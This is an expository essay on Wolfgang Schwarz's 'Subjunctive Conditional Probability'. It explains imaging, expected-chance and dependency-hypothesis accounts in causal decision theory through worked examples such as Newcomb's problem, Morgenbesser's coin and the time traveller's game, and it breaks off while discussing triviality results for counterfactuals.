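# Wolfgang Schwarz's "Subjunctive Conditional Probability" and imaging in causal decision theory

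## Two kinds of supposition, and how imaging gives causal decision theory its probabilities

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice that ranks the acts open to a person by how good things would be if the person performed each one, weighting each act's possible results by their probability. Since nobody performs more than one of these acts, most of these probabilities concern what would happen under an assumption that turns out to be false. Probability theory has no agreed formula for these probabilities.

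Wolfgang Schwarz's "Subjunctive Conditional Probability" (published online in 2016 and in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* in 2018) compares the main candidates for such a formula. One candidate is imaging, a rule for moving probability from one possible world (a complete way things might be) to another. Schwarz also defends the idea that the probability of B on the supposition that A were true is the same as the probability of the statement "if A were true, B would be true". He responds to three arguments that this idea leads to absurdity, but leaves open how these probabilities depend on what the person believes about the actual world.

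### Two ways to suppose the same thing

Schwarz opens with an example about *Hamlet*. If we suppose that Shakespeare in fact didn't write it, we conclude that somebody else did, because the play exists. If we suppose instead that Shakespeare *hadn't* written it, we conclude that very likely nobody would have. Philosophers call the supposition that A is in fact true indicative, and the supposition that A were true subjunctive, after the grammatical moods that usually mark the difference in English.

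Indicative supposition has a standard formula. Write P for a person's credences, that is, their degrees of belief, modelled as probabilities. Then

P(B/A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Applying this formula is called conditioning on A. One discards every possibility in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The person keeps everything else they know, including the fact that people have been performing *Hamlet* for centuries. The formula therefore doesn't work for the other kind of supposition. Schwarz writes P(B//A) for the probability that B would be the case if A were the case.

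In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) say that supposing something indicatively means treating it like a new piece of evidence, whereas subjunctive supposition follows causal and other worldly connections and sets some of the evidence aside. They disagree with Schwarz about which kind to use in testing hypotheses. Schwarz uses indicative supposition, so that evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more probable supposing the hypothesis true than supposing it false. Elstein and Williams object that this doesn't really test the hypothesis, because someone who has just watched an explosion will still believe it happened under almost any indicative supposition. They think the tester should ask what would have happened if a given chemical had been present. Both sides agree that choice calls for subjunctive supposition, since someone deciding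 what to do needs to know what each option would bring about.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case for telling the two apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised it and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone ("one-box") or both ("two-box"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1 million if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

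One-boxers point out that those who one-box mostly leave with $1 million, while those who two-box mostly leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking just the one. They concede that one-boxers end up richer, but say this is because the set-up rewards irrationality. The predictor is fanciful, but the same structure occurs in medicine, where a condition can cause both an illness and an attractive habit, so the habit is evidence of the illness but doesn't cause it.

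If we suppose indicatively that the agent one-boxes, the box is probably full, because the choice is evidence of the forecast. If we instead suppose this subjunctively, the agent would get a million if the box is in fact full and nothing if it is in fact empty. As Schwarz observes, we hold the actual content of the box fixed, and we are unsure what the agent would get only because we are unsure what is in it.

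### Simple imaging

David Lewis turned this thought into a rule in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). Start with the possible worlds, each carrying some share of the person's credence, and take a supposition A. For every world w, find the single world that would be actual if A were true. Call it w_A, the A-world closest to w. Where A is already true at w, w_A is just w. Now move the whole of w's probability to w_A, and do the same for every other world. P(B//A) is the total that ends up on worlds where B is true:

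P(B//A) = Σ P(w) × [B at w_A],

where the bracket is 1 if B is true at w_A and 0 if it is false.

Lewis illustrates the difference with three worlds that each have probability 1/3, an example Eva and Hartmann (2017) repeat in *Imaging Uncertainty*. A is true at only the first two worlds, and the second is the closest A-world to the third. Conditioning on A gives the first two worlds probability 1/2 each. Imaging on A moves the third world's probability to the second, so the first keeps 1/3 and the second has 2/3. Lewis thought each method was a minimal change in its own way. Conditioning preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the remaining worlds, while imaging moves no probability further than necessary.

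Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging with a picture borrowed from Bas van Fraassen. Credence is mud on a table top, deeper where a world is more probable. Conditioning on A wipes away all the mud outside region A, while imaging on A slides each bit of that mud to the nearest point inside the region. If region A has no mud to start with, conditioning fails because the ratio formula divides by zero, but imaging still gives an answer. This is a practical advantage, because it lets a person who is sure of not doing something work out what would happen if they did.

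The rule doesn't determine which A-world counts as closest. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers need the closest A-world to any given world to have the same contents in the opaque box as that world.

The table's second column gives the credences of an agent who leans towards two-boxing and thinks the predictor is 90 percent reliable.

| World | Credence | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing | Conditioned on two-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
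|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one-box | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, one-box | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, two-box | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Empty, two-box | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Expected payoff | | $900,000 | $260,000 | $101,000 | $261,000 |

Conditioning on one-boxing removes the two-boxing worlds and divides the probabilities of the remaining worlds by 0.20, the credence in one-boxing. The full box then has probability 0.18/0.20 = 0.9, so the expected payoff is $900,000. Conditioning on two-boxing divides by 0.80, so the full box has probability only 0.08/0.80 = 0.1. The expected payoff is then 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so conditioning strongly favors one-boxing.

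Imaging on one-boxing keeps all the probability and moves each two-boxing world's share to the one-boxing world with the same box contents. The one-boxing world with a full box gains 0.08, going from 0.18 to 0.26, and the one with an empty box gains 0.72, going from 0.02 to 0.74. The expected payoff is 0.26 × $1,000,000 = $260,000. Imaging on two-boxing moves probability in the other direction. The two-boxing world with a full box goes from 0.08 to 0.26, the one with an empty box goes from 0.72 to 0.74, and the expected payoff is 0.26 × $1,001,000 + 0.74 × $1,000 = $261,000.

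Under imaging, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the agent's credences. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. Imaging on either act leaves q unchanged, since it moves no probability between worlds where the box is full and worlds where it is empty. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Conditioning ranks the acts differently because it lets q change with the act, from 0.9 for one-boxing to 0.1 for two-boxing.

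### The untossed coin

Simple imaging assumes that every world has exactly one closest A-world. It therefore builds in what Schwarz calls subjunctive determinacy, the assumption that enough information about the actual world would always settle what would be the case under a supposition. Schwarz asks what would have happened if he had tossed one of the coins in his pocket. It could have landed heads or tails, and nothing about the actual world, where he tossed no coin, seems to settle which. Knowing the complete physical state of the universe and all its laws would not help. Yet simple imaging has to move the probability of the actual world to a heads world or to a tails world.

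Peter Gärdenfors removed the assumption in *Imaging and Conditionalization* (1982). In place of a single destination, each world w gets an imaging function ι_w, which spreads the probability of w over several A-worlds in fixed shares. The formula becomes

P(B//A) = Σ P(w) × ι_w(B/A).

If a world where the coin stays in the pocket has credence 0.6, imaging on a toss can move just under 0.3 to heads worlds, just under 0.3 to tails worlds and the small remainder to worlds where the coin lands on its edge. Simple imaging is the special case in which all of a world's credence goes to one A-world.

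Schwarz suggests a further condition on the shares, that where A is already true at w, all of w's probability stays at w. It follows that supposing something one is already certain of changes nothing. This property is called conservativity, and it means that P(·//A) = P whenever P(A) = 1. The agent in the table has credence 0.26 that the box would be full if they one-boxed. If the agent became certain of one-boxing, that credence would rise to 0.9, the figure from conditioning, and supposing the act would leave it there. One-boxing would then be worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000, so two-boxing would still be worth $1,000 more even if the agent were certain of one-boxing.

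Schwarz also uses conservativity to show when the two kinds of supposition agree. P(B//A) equals P(B/A) exactly when becoming certain of A would leave P(B//A) unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, becoming certain of A would raise P(B//A) from 0.26 to 0.9. If the predictor merely guessed, P(B//A) would not change, and evidential and causal reasoners would both take both boxes.

### From supposition to choice

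With P(w//A) in hand, the utility of an act is an average:

U(A) = Σ P(w//A) V(w),

where V(w) measures how much the agent values world w. Causal decision theorists differ over what to put in for P(w//A).

Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972 that the weights should be credences in conditionals, and Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, worked the proposal out. Write A □→ O for the counterfactual "if A were the case, O would be the case". Their formula is U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) V(O), with a sum over possible outcomes O. In Newcomb's problem the counterfactual "if I took only the opaque box, I would get a million" is true just when the box is full, so the agent in the table has credence 0.26 in it, and the formula returns $260,000 and $261,000 again. (That P(B//A) always equals P(A □→ B) is the hypothesis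 Schwarz calls the Subjunctive Equation.)

Coin tosses are a problem here too. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land, so that "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false at every world. Then both have credence zero, so the sum is zero and the formula rates this terrible bet as highly as declining it. An imaging function that splits each world evenly between heads and tails gives the bet its correct value, minus $99.50.

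James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), therefore takes the weights from generalised imaging, as Howard Sobel had done before. The utility of A is then the sum over worlds w′ of V(w′) × Σ P(w) ι_w(w′/A). Joyce also recast the dispute with evidential decision theory, the view that recommends one-boxing, as a disagreement about supposition. Both theories evaluate an act by how good things are on the supposition that the agent performs it, but they use different kinds of supposition. Replacing P(w//A) with P(w/A) in the formula for U gives the evidential theory. Collins had already written down a neutral formula of this kind. Joyce added a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected value, and it covers both theories, depending on which kind of probability is used. Joyce favours the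 causal theory because he sees deciding as "an essentially subjunctive endeavor", in a phrase that Gallow quotes, meaning that to assess an act is to ask what would happen if one did it.

Seen this way, the formulas of Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which work with chances and causal background facts, are further proposals about P(w//A).

### A small chance of hell

Williams (2010) argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that imaging is a bad guide to action. In the paper's example, the devil offers an agent a game. If the agent declines, they get one sweet. If they play, a fair coin is tossed a great many times, and they get two sweets unless every toss lands heads, in which case they go to hell. The chance of hell is tiny, but hell is bad enough that this chance outweighs the extra sweet, so an agent who weights outcomes by their chances declines.

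An agent who images may ignore the small chance of hell. Suppose someone doesn't toss a fair coin a billion times. On the theories of counterfactuals that Lewis published in 1979 and Williams in 2008, it is true that if they did, the coin wouldn't land heads every time, because worlds with such an unusual run are never among the closest. So when the agent images on playing, none of the probability of the worlds where they don't play moves to worlds where they go to hell. Williams adds that John Hawthorne has described cases in which a theory of this type makes a counterfactual certain although the corresponding chance is only one third, so the agent would ignore the more likely result.

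Elstein and Williams later worked out what happens when the agent is unsure whether they will play. In a game of thirty tosses, hell follows thirty heads in a row, which we can assume is freakish enough for these theories to exclude. Refusing has a utility of 0, the safe result 1 and hell minus 10 billion. The chance of hell is about one in 1.07 billion, which lowers the expected utility of playing by roughly 9.3, to about −8.3. But if the agent is only 5 percent confident of playing, the worlds where they play keep that 5 percent by conservativity, and a few of these are hell worlds. The other 95 percent all moves to safe worlds. Hell therefore gets a twentieth of its proper weight, the expected utility of playing comes to about +0.5, and the agent plays. Worse, they would choose this game over one in which hell follows some particular jumbled sequence of thirty tosses together with a further,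 nearly certain event. They would do so even though the second game has a slightly lower chance of hell, because nobody's theory excludes a jumbled sequence.

An obvious answer is that the theories of counterfactuals are at fault. Elstein and Williams call that reasonable, though it has a drawback. Those theories exclude freak events so that everyday claims can be true. For example, it is true that a glass would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor only if the glass would not tunnel through the floor.

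Joyce's own text also provides a partial defence. According to Gallow, Joyce requires P(C//A) to be no lower than the chance one expects C would have if A were true, and no higher than one minus the chance one expects not-C would have. In the devil's game these limits are equal, so the probability of hell must equal its chance. But Joyce also proved that P(C//A) is never lower than the credence in A □→ C, and on the Lewis or Williams account that credence exceeds the chance of the safe result, which contradicts the first requirement. The objection is thus fatal to Joyce's imaging combined with those accounts of counterfactuals, and Joyce can escape it by saying only that the coin almost certainly wouldn't land heads every time. That seems a small concession compared with accepting a theory that recommends playing the devil's game.

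Schwarz's blog post *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* gave a more general answer to a related worry of Williams's, that imaging might conflict with the idea that subjunctive probabilities are expected chances. It calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe", because the rule alone doesn't fix what share of each world's probability goes to each A-world. If the shares are proportional to P(w/A) for every world, imaging becomes ordinary conditioning. If they are the objective chances of the various A-worlds given A, P(B//A) is the expected chance of B given A. In that case, each world where the agent declines the devil's game transfers only about one part in a billion of its probability to worlds where the agent goes to hell, and the agent refuses to play. Williams had left room for this, since the objection is to any version of imaging that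 departs from expected chance. So Schwarz and Williams don't really disagree about this game, but the chances produce the right verdict, and a defender of imaging still has to explain where the shares come from.

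## Chances, dependency hypotheses and evidence about how a chance process turns out

If objective chances supply the shares, imaging turns into an account that Brian Skyrms proposed in the 1980s. Write Ch(B/A) for the conditional chance of B given A, which is an objective probability and not anyone's credence. On the expected-chance account,

P(B//A) = Σ P(Ch(B/A) = x) × x,

where the sum runs over the values x that the chance might have. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 0.8 chance of heads gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 for heads on the supposition of a toss.

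Schwarz puts the account in the form of Gärdenfors's formula by summing over worlds instead of values: P(B//A) = Σ P(w) × Ch_w(B/A), where Ch_w gives the chances at world w.

In Newcomb's problem, the chance of getting nothing given one-boxing is 1 if the opaque box is empty and 0 if it is full, so the account gives the same figures as simple imaging and favours two-boxing.

### From chances to dependency hypotheses

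Physics doesn't assign conditional chances for many suppositions. For example, the supposition that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet* is too unspecific for quantum mechanics or statistical mechanics to give a probability that Marlowe wrote it. To cover such cases, Schwarz uses the Principal Principle, David Lewis's 1980 rule that rational credence follows known chance. In its simple form, P(B/Ch(B) = x) = x, so someone who knows only that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads should have credence 0.5 in heads. The conditional version says that given A and the information that Ch(B/A) = x, one's credence in B should be x.

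Now sort the possible worlds into groups K₁, K₂ and so on, so that worlds in the same group agree about all the relevant chances. The expected-chance account then becomes

P(B//A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × Chᵢ(B/A),

where Chᵢ is the chance function that Kᵢ specifies. By the conditional principle, Chᵢ(B/A) equals the credence P(B/A and Kᵢ). Substituting one for the other gives

P(B//A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × P(B/A and Kᵢ).

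Chances no longer appear in the formula, so it works even when Kᵢ doesn't assign a chance to B given A, as long as A and Kᵢ together have nonzero probability.

This is the formula behind Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory. Lewis called the Kᵢ dependency hypotheses because each one settles how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem there are two, "the box is full" and "the box is empty". As Gallow explains, Lewis built dependency hypotheses out of counterfactuals such as "if I did this, the chances would be such and such", with one for each available act. Skyrms distrusted unanalysed counterfactuals and instead used maximally specific descriptions of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Both then set U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), where V(A and K) is the average value of the worlds in which A and K are both true,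 weighted by the agent's credences.

Lewis's account is also a case of imaging. The probability of each world w moves to the A-worlds that share its dependency hypothesis K_w, and is divided among them according to P(·/A and K_w). The shares depend partly on the agent's beliefs, whereas in Skyrms's account they depend only on w.

Gallow proves that the theories of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce assign the same utilities if three conditions hold. The agent must follow the Principal Principle, the imaging function must match the chances that would obtain if the agent acted, and the agent must have no inadmissible information. Inadmissible information is evidence about how a chance process turns out that goes beyond information about its chances, such as a report from a reliable crystal ball or the memory of seeing a coin land.

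### Knowing more than the chances

Schwarz collects cases in which someone has evidence about how a chance process turns out. The best known comes from Sidney Morgenbesser. A fair coin has landed heads, and you didn't bet on it. If you had bet on heads, you would have won, at least if betting would not have affected the toss. But just before the toss, the chance of winning given a bet on heads was 1/2. The expected-chance account therefore gives a probability of 1/2 that you would have won if you had bet on heads, when it should be close to 1.

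In another case, you can choose whether to toss a fair coin. You get 1 unit of utility if it lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. You are confident that you will toss it, and you rationally think it will land heads. Schwarz notes that this belief could be rational if the coin's chances are those of statistical mechanics and you have fine control over how you toss it. You should toss, but on the expected-chance account the value of tossing is 0, the same as not tossing.

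The account also conflicts with conservativity, the condition that supposing something already certain changes nothing. If you know that a fair coin was tossed and landed heads, by conservativity the probability of heads on the supposition of a toss is 1, but the expected chance of heads is 1/2. Schwarz admits that intuition helps less here, since it sounds silly to ask what would be the case if the coin had been tossed when everyone knows it was. He counts this in favour of conservativity, which implies that the question is pointless. The expected-chance account doesn't explain what is wrong with asking it.

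All these cases violate the conditional Principal Principle too. Lewis had already restricted the principle to ultimate priors, which are rational credences that have not yet taken in any information about the world. Skyrms restricted the expected-chance account in the same way. Schwarz hopes that both the principle and the account also hold for later credences that include no inadmissible information. That would cover most of the suppositions people care about, because it is hard to have evidence about the outcome of a process that hasn't happened yet, or never will.

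### The cat in the laboratory

Schwarz's hardest case for these accounts involves a cat that spent the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance that a fatal dose of radiation was released was 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2. In the morning the cat walked out unharmed. On the supposition that the cat stayed in room 2, the expected-chance account gives a probability of 0.02 that it survived. Schwarz thinks the answer should be more than 1/2, because we know that the cat survived and it may well have been in room 2.

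Lewis's formula errs in the opposite direction. Since we are certain that the cat survived, our credence in its survival is 1 given any room and any dependency hypothesis, so the formula makes it certain that the cat would have survived in room 2. That is too high, because the cat may have been in room 1, and in that case it would very probably have died in room 2. The formula applies evidence about what happened in the room where the cat was to a room where it may never have been.

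A natural repair is to keep the current credences in the dependency hypotheses but replace the other factor with an ultimate prior P₀:

P(B//A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × P₀(B/A and Kᵢ).

P₀ doesn't include the news that the cat survived. But if the Kᵢ are hypotheses about chance, P₀(Survive/Room 2 and K) is just the chance, and we get 0.02 again. Adding more information about the state of the world up to the previous evening doesn't help, because none of it would raise the prior probability of survival above 1/2. Schwarz asks whether the dependency hypotheses should specify how the chance process turned out, for example that there was no radiation in room 2, or that the cat survived. He doesn't answer the question.

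### Does imaging do better?

Schwarz says that imaging based on similarity between worlds has the same problem. On the usual view, the closest worlds where A is true match the actual world until shortly before the time of A and then develop according to the actual laws. If those laws are chancy, many worlds qualify, and imaging needs a rule for dividing the probability among them. Schwarz sees no candidates except objective chance and prior probability, which give the wrong results in the cases above.

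This seems too pessimistic about the cat. Chance only has to divide the probability of worlds where A is false. Schwarz's own condition on imaging functions, which yields conservativity, says that worlds where A is true keep all of theirs. His paper doesn't put a number on the result, but we can calculate one. Suppose the cat was equally likely to enter either room. Its chance of surviving was 0.01 in room 1 and 0.02 in room 2, so given that it survived, the probability that it was in room 2 is 0.02/0.03, or 2/3. Those worlds stay where they are, and the cat survives in all of them. The remaining 1/3 moves from room 1 to room 2, where the chance of survival is 0.02. The total is

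2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.67,

which meets Schwarz's demand. The figure also responds sensibly to the evidence. If the cat had been nine times as likely to enter room 1, the same calculation would give about 0.20, as it should, since the cat would then probably owe its survival to luck in room 1.

The same rule handles the optimistic coin-tosser. Suppose you are 90 percent confident that you will toss the coin, and 80 percent confident that it will land heads if you do. Then the probability of heads on the supposition of a toss is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Tossing therefore has a utility of 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, so you should toss.

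In *Letters from long ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) defends a decision theory of this kind, based on "centered chances". Rabinowicz concedes that these chances are hard to define precisely, and expects the theory's practical advice to differ from that of its rivals only in some peculiar cases.

Lewis could not simply add the condition to his own formula, because two worlds where you toss the coin, one with heads and one with tails, can share a dependency hypothesis. The formula then spreads the probability of both over the same mixture of heads and tails worlds, so neither world keeps its own probability.

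Morgenbesser's coin remains a problem. You know that you didn't bet, so the worlds where you bet have no probability to keep, and if chances determine how the rest of the probability is divided among them, the probability of winning is still 1/2. Keeping the result of the toss fixed helps, because betting would not have affected it.

### The time traveller's game

The difference between Lewis's formula and conservative imaging matters in practice when the agent learns about the future. Schwarz's 2008 blog post *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* describes a time traveller who offers you a game. You may toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. The traveller has seen today's results and tells you that every fair coin tossed today lands tails. You trust the report and must decide whether to toss.

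Let q be your credence that you will toss. Worlds where you toss are all tails worlds and keep their probability q. The traveller hasn't said anything about tosses that never take place, so imaging divides the other 1 − q evenly between heads and tails. The utility of tossing is therefore

q × (−1) + (1 − q) × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.5 − 1.5q.

Not tossing is worth 0, so you should toss if q is below 1/3 and not if it is above. In Schwarz's words, "You should do whatever you think you won't actually do." As you become certain that you will toss, the utility of tossing approaches −$1, which the post mistakenly gives as −$2.

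Lewis's formula gives −$1 whatever q is, because the only dependency hypothesis to consider is that a toss has an even chance of either result, and you are certain of tails given that you toss. Evidential decision theory gives the same value, so you should refuse according to both theories.

Schwarz doesn't choose between these answers in the post. If refusing is clearly right, then counterfactuals are sometimes the wrong guide to your options, and a causal decision theorist should side with Lewis against Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce. But someone who refuses has to admit that tossing would have had an expected value of $0.50. If that makes refusing irrational too, or if the right choice depends on what you expect to do, then the game counts against both Lewis and evidential decision theory.

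The later paper doesn't discuss the game, but it gives some support to the second view. Schwarz argues that if B is certain and A isn't, P(B/A) is 1, while P(B//A) should be lower as long as it may be a matter of chance whether B would follow from A. Let B be "no fair coin lands heads today" and A be "you toss". Then Lewis's formula makes the probability that you would lose too high.

A reader of the post objected that the traveller can't inform you about the actual world without also informing you about counterfactual ones, since the truth of counterfactuals depends on similarity to the actual world. This objection requires a world to count as closer just because an extra toss also landed tails there. It is hard to see why it should, since the extra toss would have been a separate chance event that the other coins didn't influence.

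### Is this a problem for causal decision theory?

Lewis wrote that cases of foreknowledge are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but didn't explain why. Schwarz's explanation is that Lewis's formula gives the wrong subjunctive probabilities in these cases, and it isn't clear what should replace the formula.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, sees a conflict within Lewis's views. Lewis lets evidence from a crystal ball override the chances when someone forms a credence, but doesn't let such evidence override causal beliefs when someone chooses an act. Price's remedy extends Ned Hall's idea of treating all evidence as admissible. A reliable crystal ball is then evidence that the chances are strange, and a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem can be evidence that the causal relations are strange.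 In the most supernatural versions of that problem, Price recommends one-boxing. In the time traveller's game, the proposal would presumably make tails nearly certain if you tossed, so you should refuse. The drawback is that an ordinary fair coin stops being fair because of the traveller's report.

*Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow 2022) instead treats the coin as fair and faults theories of subjunctive supposition. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin whatever you do. You can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 on heads, but an oracle, whose reports come from the future, tells you that the coin will land tails. If the imaging function follows chance, the expected value of betting is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so causal decision theory recommends a bet you know you will lose.

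Gallow uses the name Strong Centering for the requirement that worlds where you bet keep their probability when you suppose that you bet. This requirement alone still gives the wrong answer. It makes betting worth 25 − 75q dollars, where q is your credence that you will bet, and so recommends betting to someone who is confident they will refuse. Gallow therefore adds Causal Independence, under which supposing a different choice must leave unchanged whatever your choice has no causal influence on. The coin lands tails in every world you give any credence, and it would still land tails if you bet, so betting is worth −$50. The same constraint gives the right answer for Morgenbesser's coin.

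It also answers Schwarz's question about the cat. If the cat's location has no influence on the radiation, we hold fixed the absence of radiation in room 2 but not the cat's survival. The probability that room 2 was safe is again 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.02.

The table compares the rules, with q as the agent's credence in the act. (For Morgenbesser's coin, Lewis's formula needs q to be above zero.)

| Case | Expected chance | Lewis's formula with current credences | Conservative imaging, otherwise by chance | The same with Causal Independence |
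|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning, had you bet on Morgenbesser's coin | 0.5 | 1 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| Cat's survival in room 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Value of the bet the oracle says will lose | $25 | −$50 | 25 − 75q | −$50 |
| Value of tossing in the time traveller's game | $0.50 | −$1 | 0.5 − 1.5q | 0.5 − 1.5q |

Gallow treats Lewis's formula as equivalent to the expected-chance account, because the Principal Principle normally makes the two equal. Schwarz's post applies the formula with the agent's current credences, as the table does. The choice between these readings matters only when the agent has foreknowledge, in which case it can reverse the advice.

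Causal Independence can't settle the time traveller's game, because there would be no toss without your choice. Gallow discusses a similar case in which you must flip either a black coin, which has a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white one, which has a 2/3 chance of tails. Flipping black wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails, while flipping white wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Flipping black is then worth 30 − 120q dollars, where q is your credence that you will flip it. According to the theory, you should flip white if q is above 1/4 and black if it is below.

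You know that the coin you flip will land tails, but you don't know that it would land tails whichever one you flipped. Gallow calls it fatalism to argue that you should flip white because the coin will land tails whatever you do. If a friend were making the choice, the option they didn't take would have been better either way. If they flip black, they lose $90 they could have kept. If they flip white, the oracle was talking about the white coin, so they have passed up a bet on the black one with an expected value of $30.

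The same reasoning applies to the time traveller's game. If you refuse, the traveller's report was about other people's coins, and you have turned down a good bet. Causal decision theorists already face this pattern in cases without foreknowledge. In a case from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. The more confident you are that you will go to one city, the better the other looks.

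Foreknowledge can also make the theory favour whatever you expect to do. Gallow imagines a pauper who can spend their life savings on armour before a battle. The chance of survival is 90 percent with armour and 10 percent without, and an oracle says that the pauper will survive. If survival matters ten times as much as the savings, the theory recommends buying the armour if the pauper is more than 20 percent confident of buying it, and saving the money if the pauper is less confident. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on the agent's predictions in this way, and has proposed revisions elsewhere. But Gallow sees the same defect in decisions with ordinary predictors.

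This is a good defence of causal decision theory in general but, as Gallow acknowledges, not of Lewis's version. Like Schwarz, Gallow traces the bad advice to the probabilities the theory uses. Gallow also provides a rule for those probabilities, based on a diagram of which variables influence which. The rule leaves worlds where you perform the act unchanged. In other worlds, it holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence and uses conditional probabilities to determine the rest. The rule gives definite answers in all the cases above, but only if you already know what the act influences.

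## Whether these probabilities are probabilities of counterfactuals

People who have no theory of what their acts influence still have opinions about what would happen if they did this or that. Causal decision theory could take its probabilities from those opinions if the Subjunctive Equation, which Schwarz defends against its critics, is true:

P(B//A) = P(A □→ B).

The hypothesis that subjunctive conditional probabilities are probabilities of counterfactuals is appealing because "if A were the case" and "on the supposition that A were the case" seem to mean the same. If you are unsure how a coin would land on the supposition that you tossed it, you are unsure whether it would land heads if you tossed it.

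Similar evidence supports an equation for indicative conditionals, P(A → B) = P(B/A), where A → B means "if A is the case, B is the case". Lewis showed in 1976 that this equation leads to absurdity. Suppose it holds for every rational credence function, including those that result from learning something. Once you learn B, your credence in B given A is 1, so your credence in A → B is 1. If you learn instead that B is false, both are 0. Your present credence in A → B is the average of these two figures, weighted by your credences in B and not-B:

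P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not-B) = P(B).

By the equation, P(B/A) then also equals P(B), so A is never evidence for or against B. Philosophers call proofs like this triviality results because only trivial credence functions satisfy the conclusion.

Lewis's proof doesn't directly affect the Subjunctive Equation, since learning B needn't make you certain that B would be the case if A were. But around 2010 Briggs, Williams and Hannes Leitgeb independently found triviality results for counterfactuals. Schwarz argues that each result depends on another premise besides the Subjunctive Equation, and that this other premise is false.

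### Leitgeb's argument

In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, Leitgeb (2012) combines the Subjunctive Equation with the expected-chance account. For any world w to which you give some credence, P_w is the credence function you would have if you became certain that w is actual. By the Subjunctive Equation, P_w(A □→ B) = P_w(B//A). By the expected-chance account, P_w(B//A) = Ch_w(B/A), since only one world is left to average over. But A □→ B is true or false at w, so P_w(A □→ B) is 1 or 0. Therefore Ch_w(B/A) is also 1 or 0, and you can't give any credence to a world where a coin has an even chance of landing heads if you toss it.

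Leitgeb gives up the Subjunctive Equation. On Leitgeb's view, the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when the chance of B given A is very high. Leitgeb distinguishes the degree to which you should accept a counterfactual, which depends on the expected chance, from the degree to which you should believe that it is true. If you know that a coin is fair, you should accept "it would land heads if I tossed it" to degree 1/2, but you should be certain that it isn't true.

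Schwarz instead rejects using the expected-chance account. If you know which world is actual, you know how every chance process turned out, and the account already fails for people with such knowledge, as with Morgenbesser's coin.

This is a good reply for a tossed coin, but it is less convincing for a coin that stays in your pocket, because then there is no outcome to know about. To apply the reply to the untossed coin, Schwarz would have to say that a complete description of the world includes how the coin would have landed.

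### Williams's argument

Williams's argument, published in 2012, uses only people who have no inadmissible information. Suppose such a person learns the chance of B given A and the chance of A □→ B. By the expected-chance account, their P(B//A) should equal the first chance. By the Principal Principle, their credence in A □→ B should equal the second. The Subjunctive Equation makes these credences equal, so the chances are equal too:

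Ch(A □→ B) = Ch(B/A).

This is the indicative equation with chances in place of credences. Williams also assumes that chances can evolve by conditionalisation, so that when B happens, the new chances are the old chances given B. Lewis's proof then shows that Ch(A □→ B) = Ch(B). Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that you will toss a fair coin. The chance of heads is then 5 percent, so the chance that the coin would land heads if you tossed it would also have to be 5 percent, which is absurd.

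Schwarz shows that the Principal Principle conflicts with this assumption about chances even without the Subjunctive Equation. Let H be the hypothesis that f is the chance function. Anyone certain of H has credence 1 in H, so by the Principal Principle f must give H probability 1. Now suppose B happens and the chances become f given B. Conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so the new chance function still gives H probability 1. But by the Principal Principle, it should give H probability 0.

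Schwarz therefore adopts the New Principle, which Lewis and Hall proposed in 1994 for other reasons:

P₀(A/H) = f(A/H).

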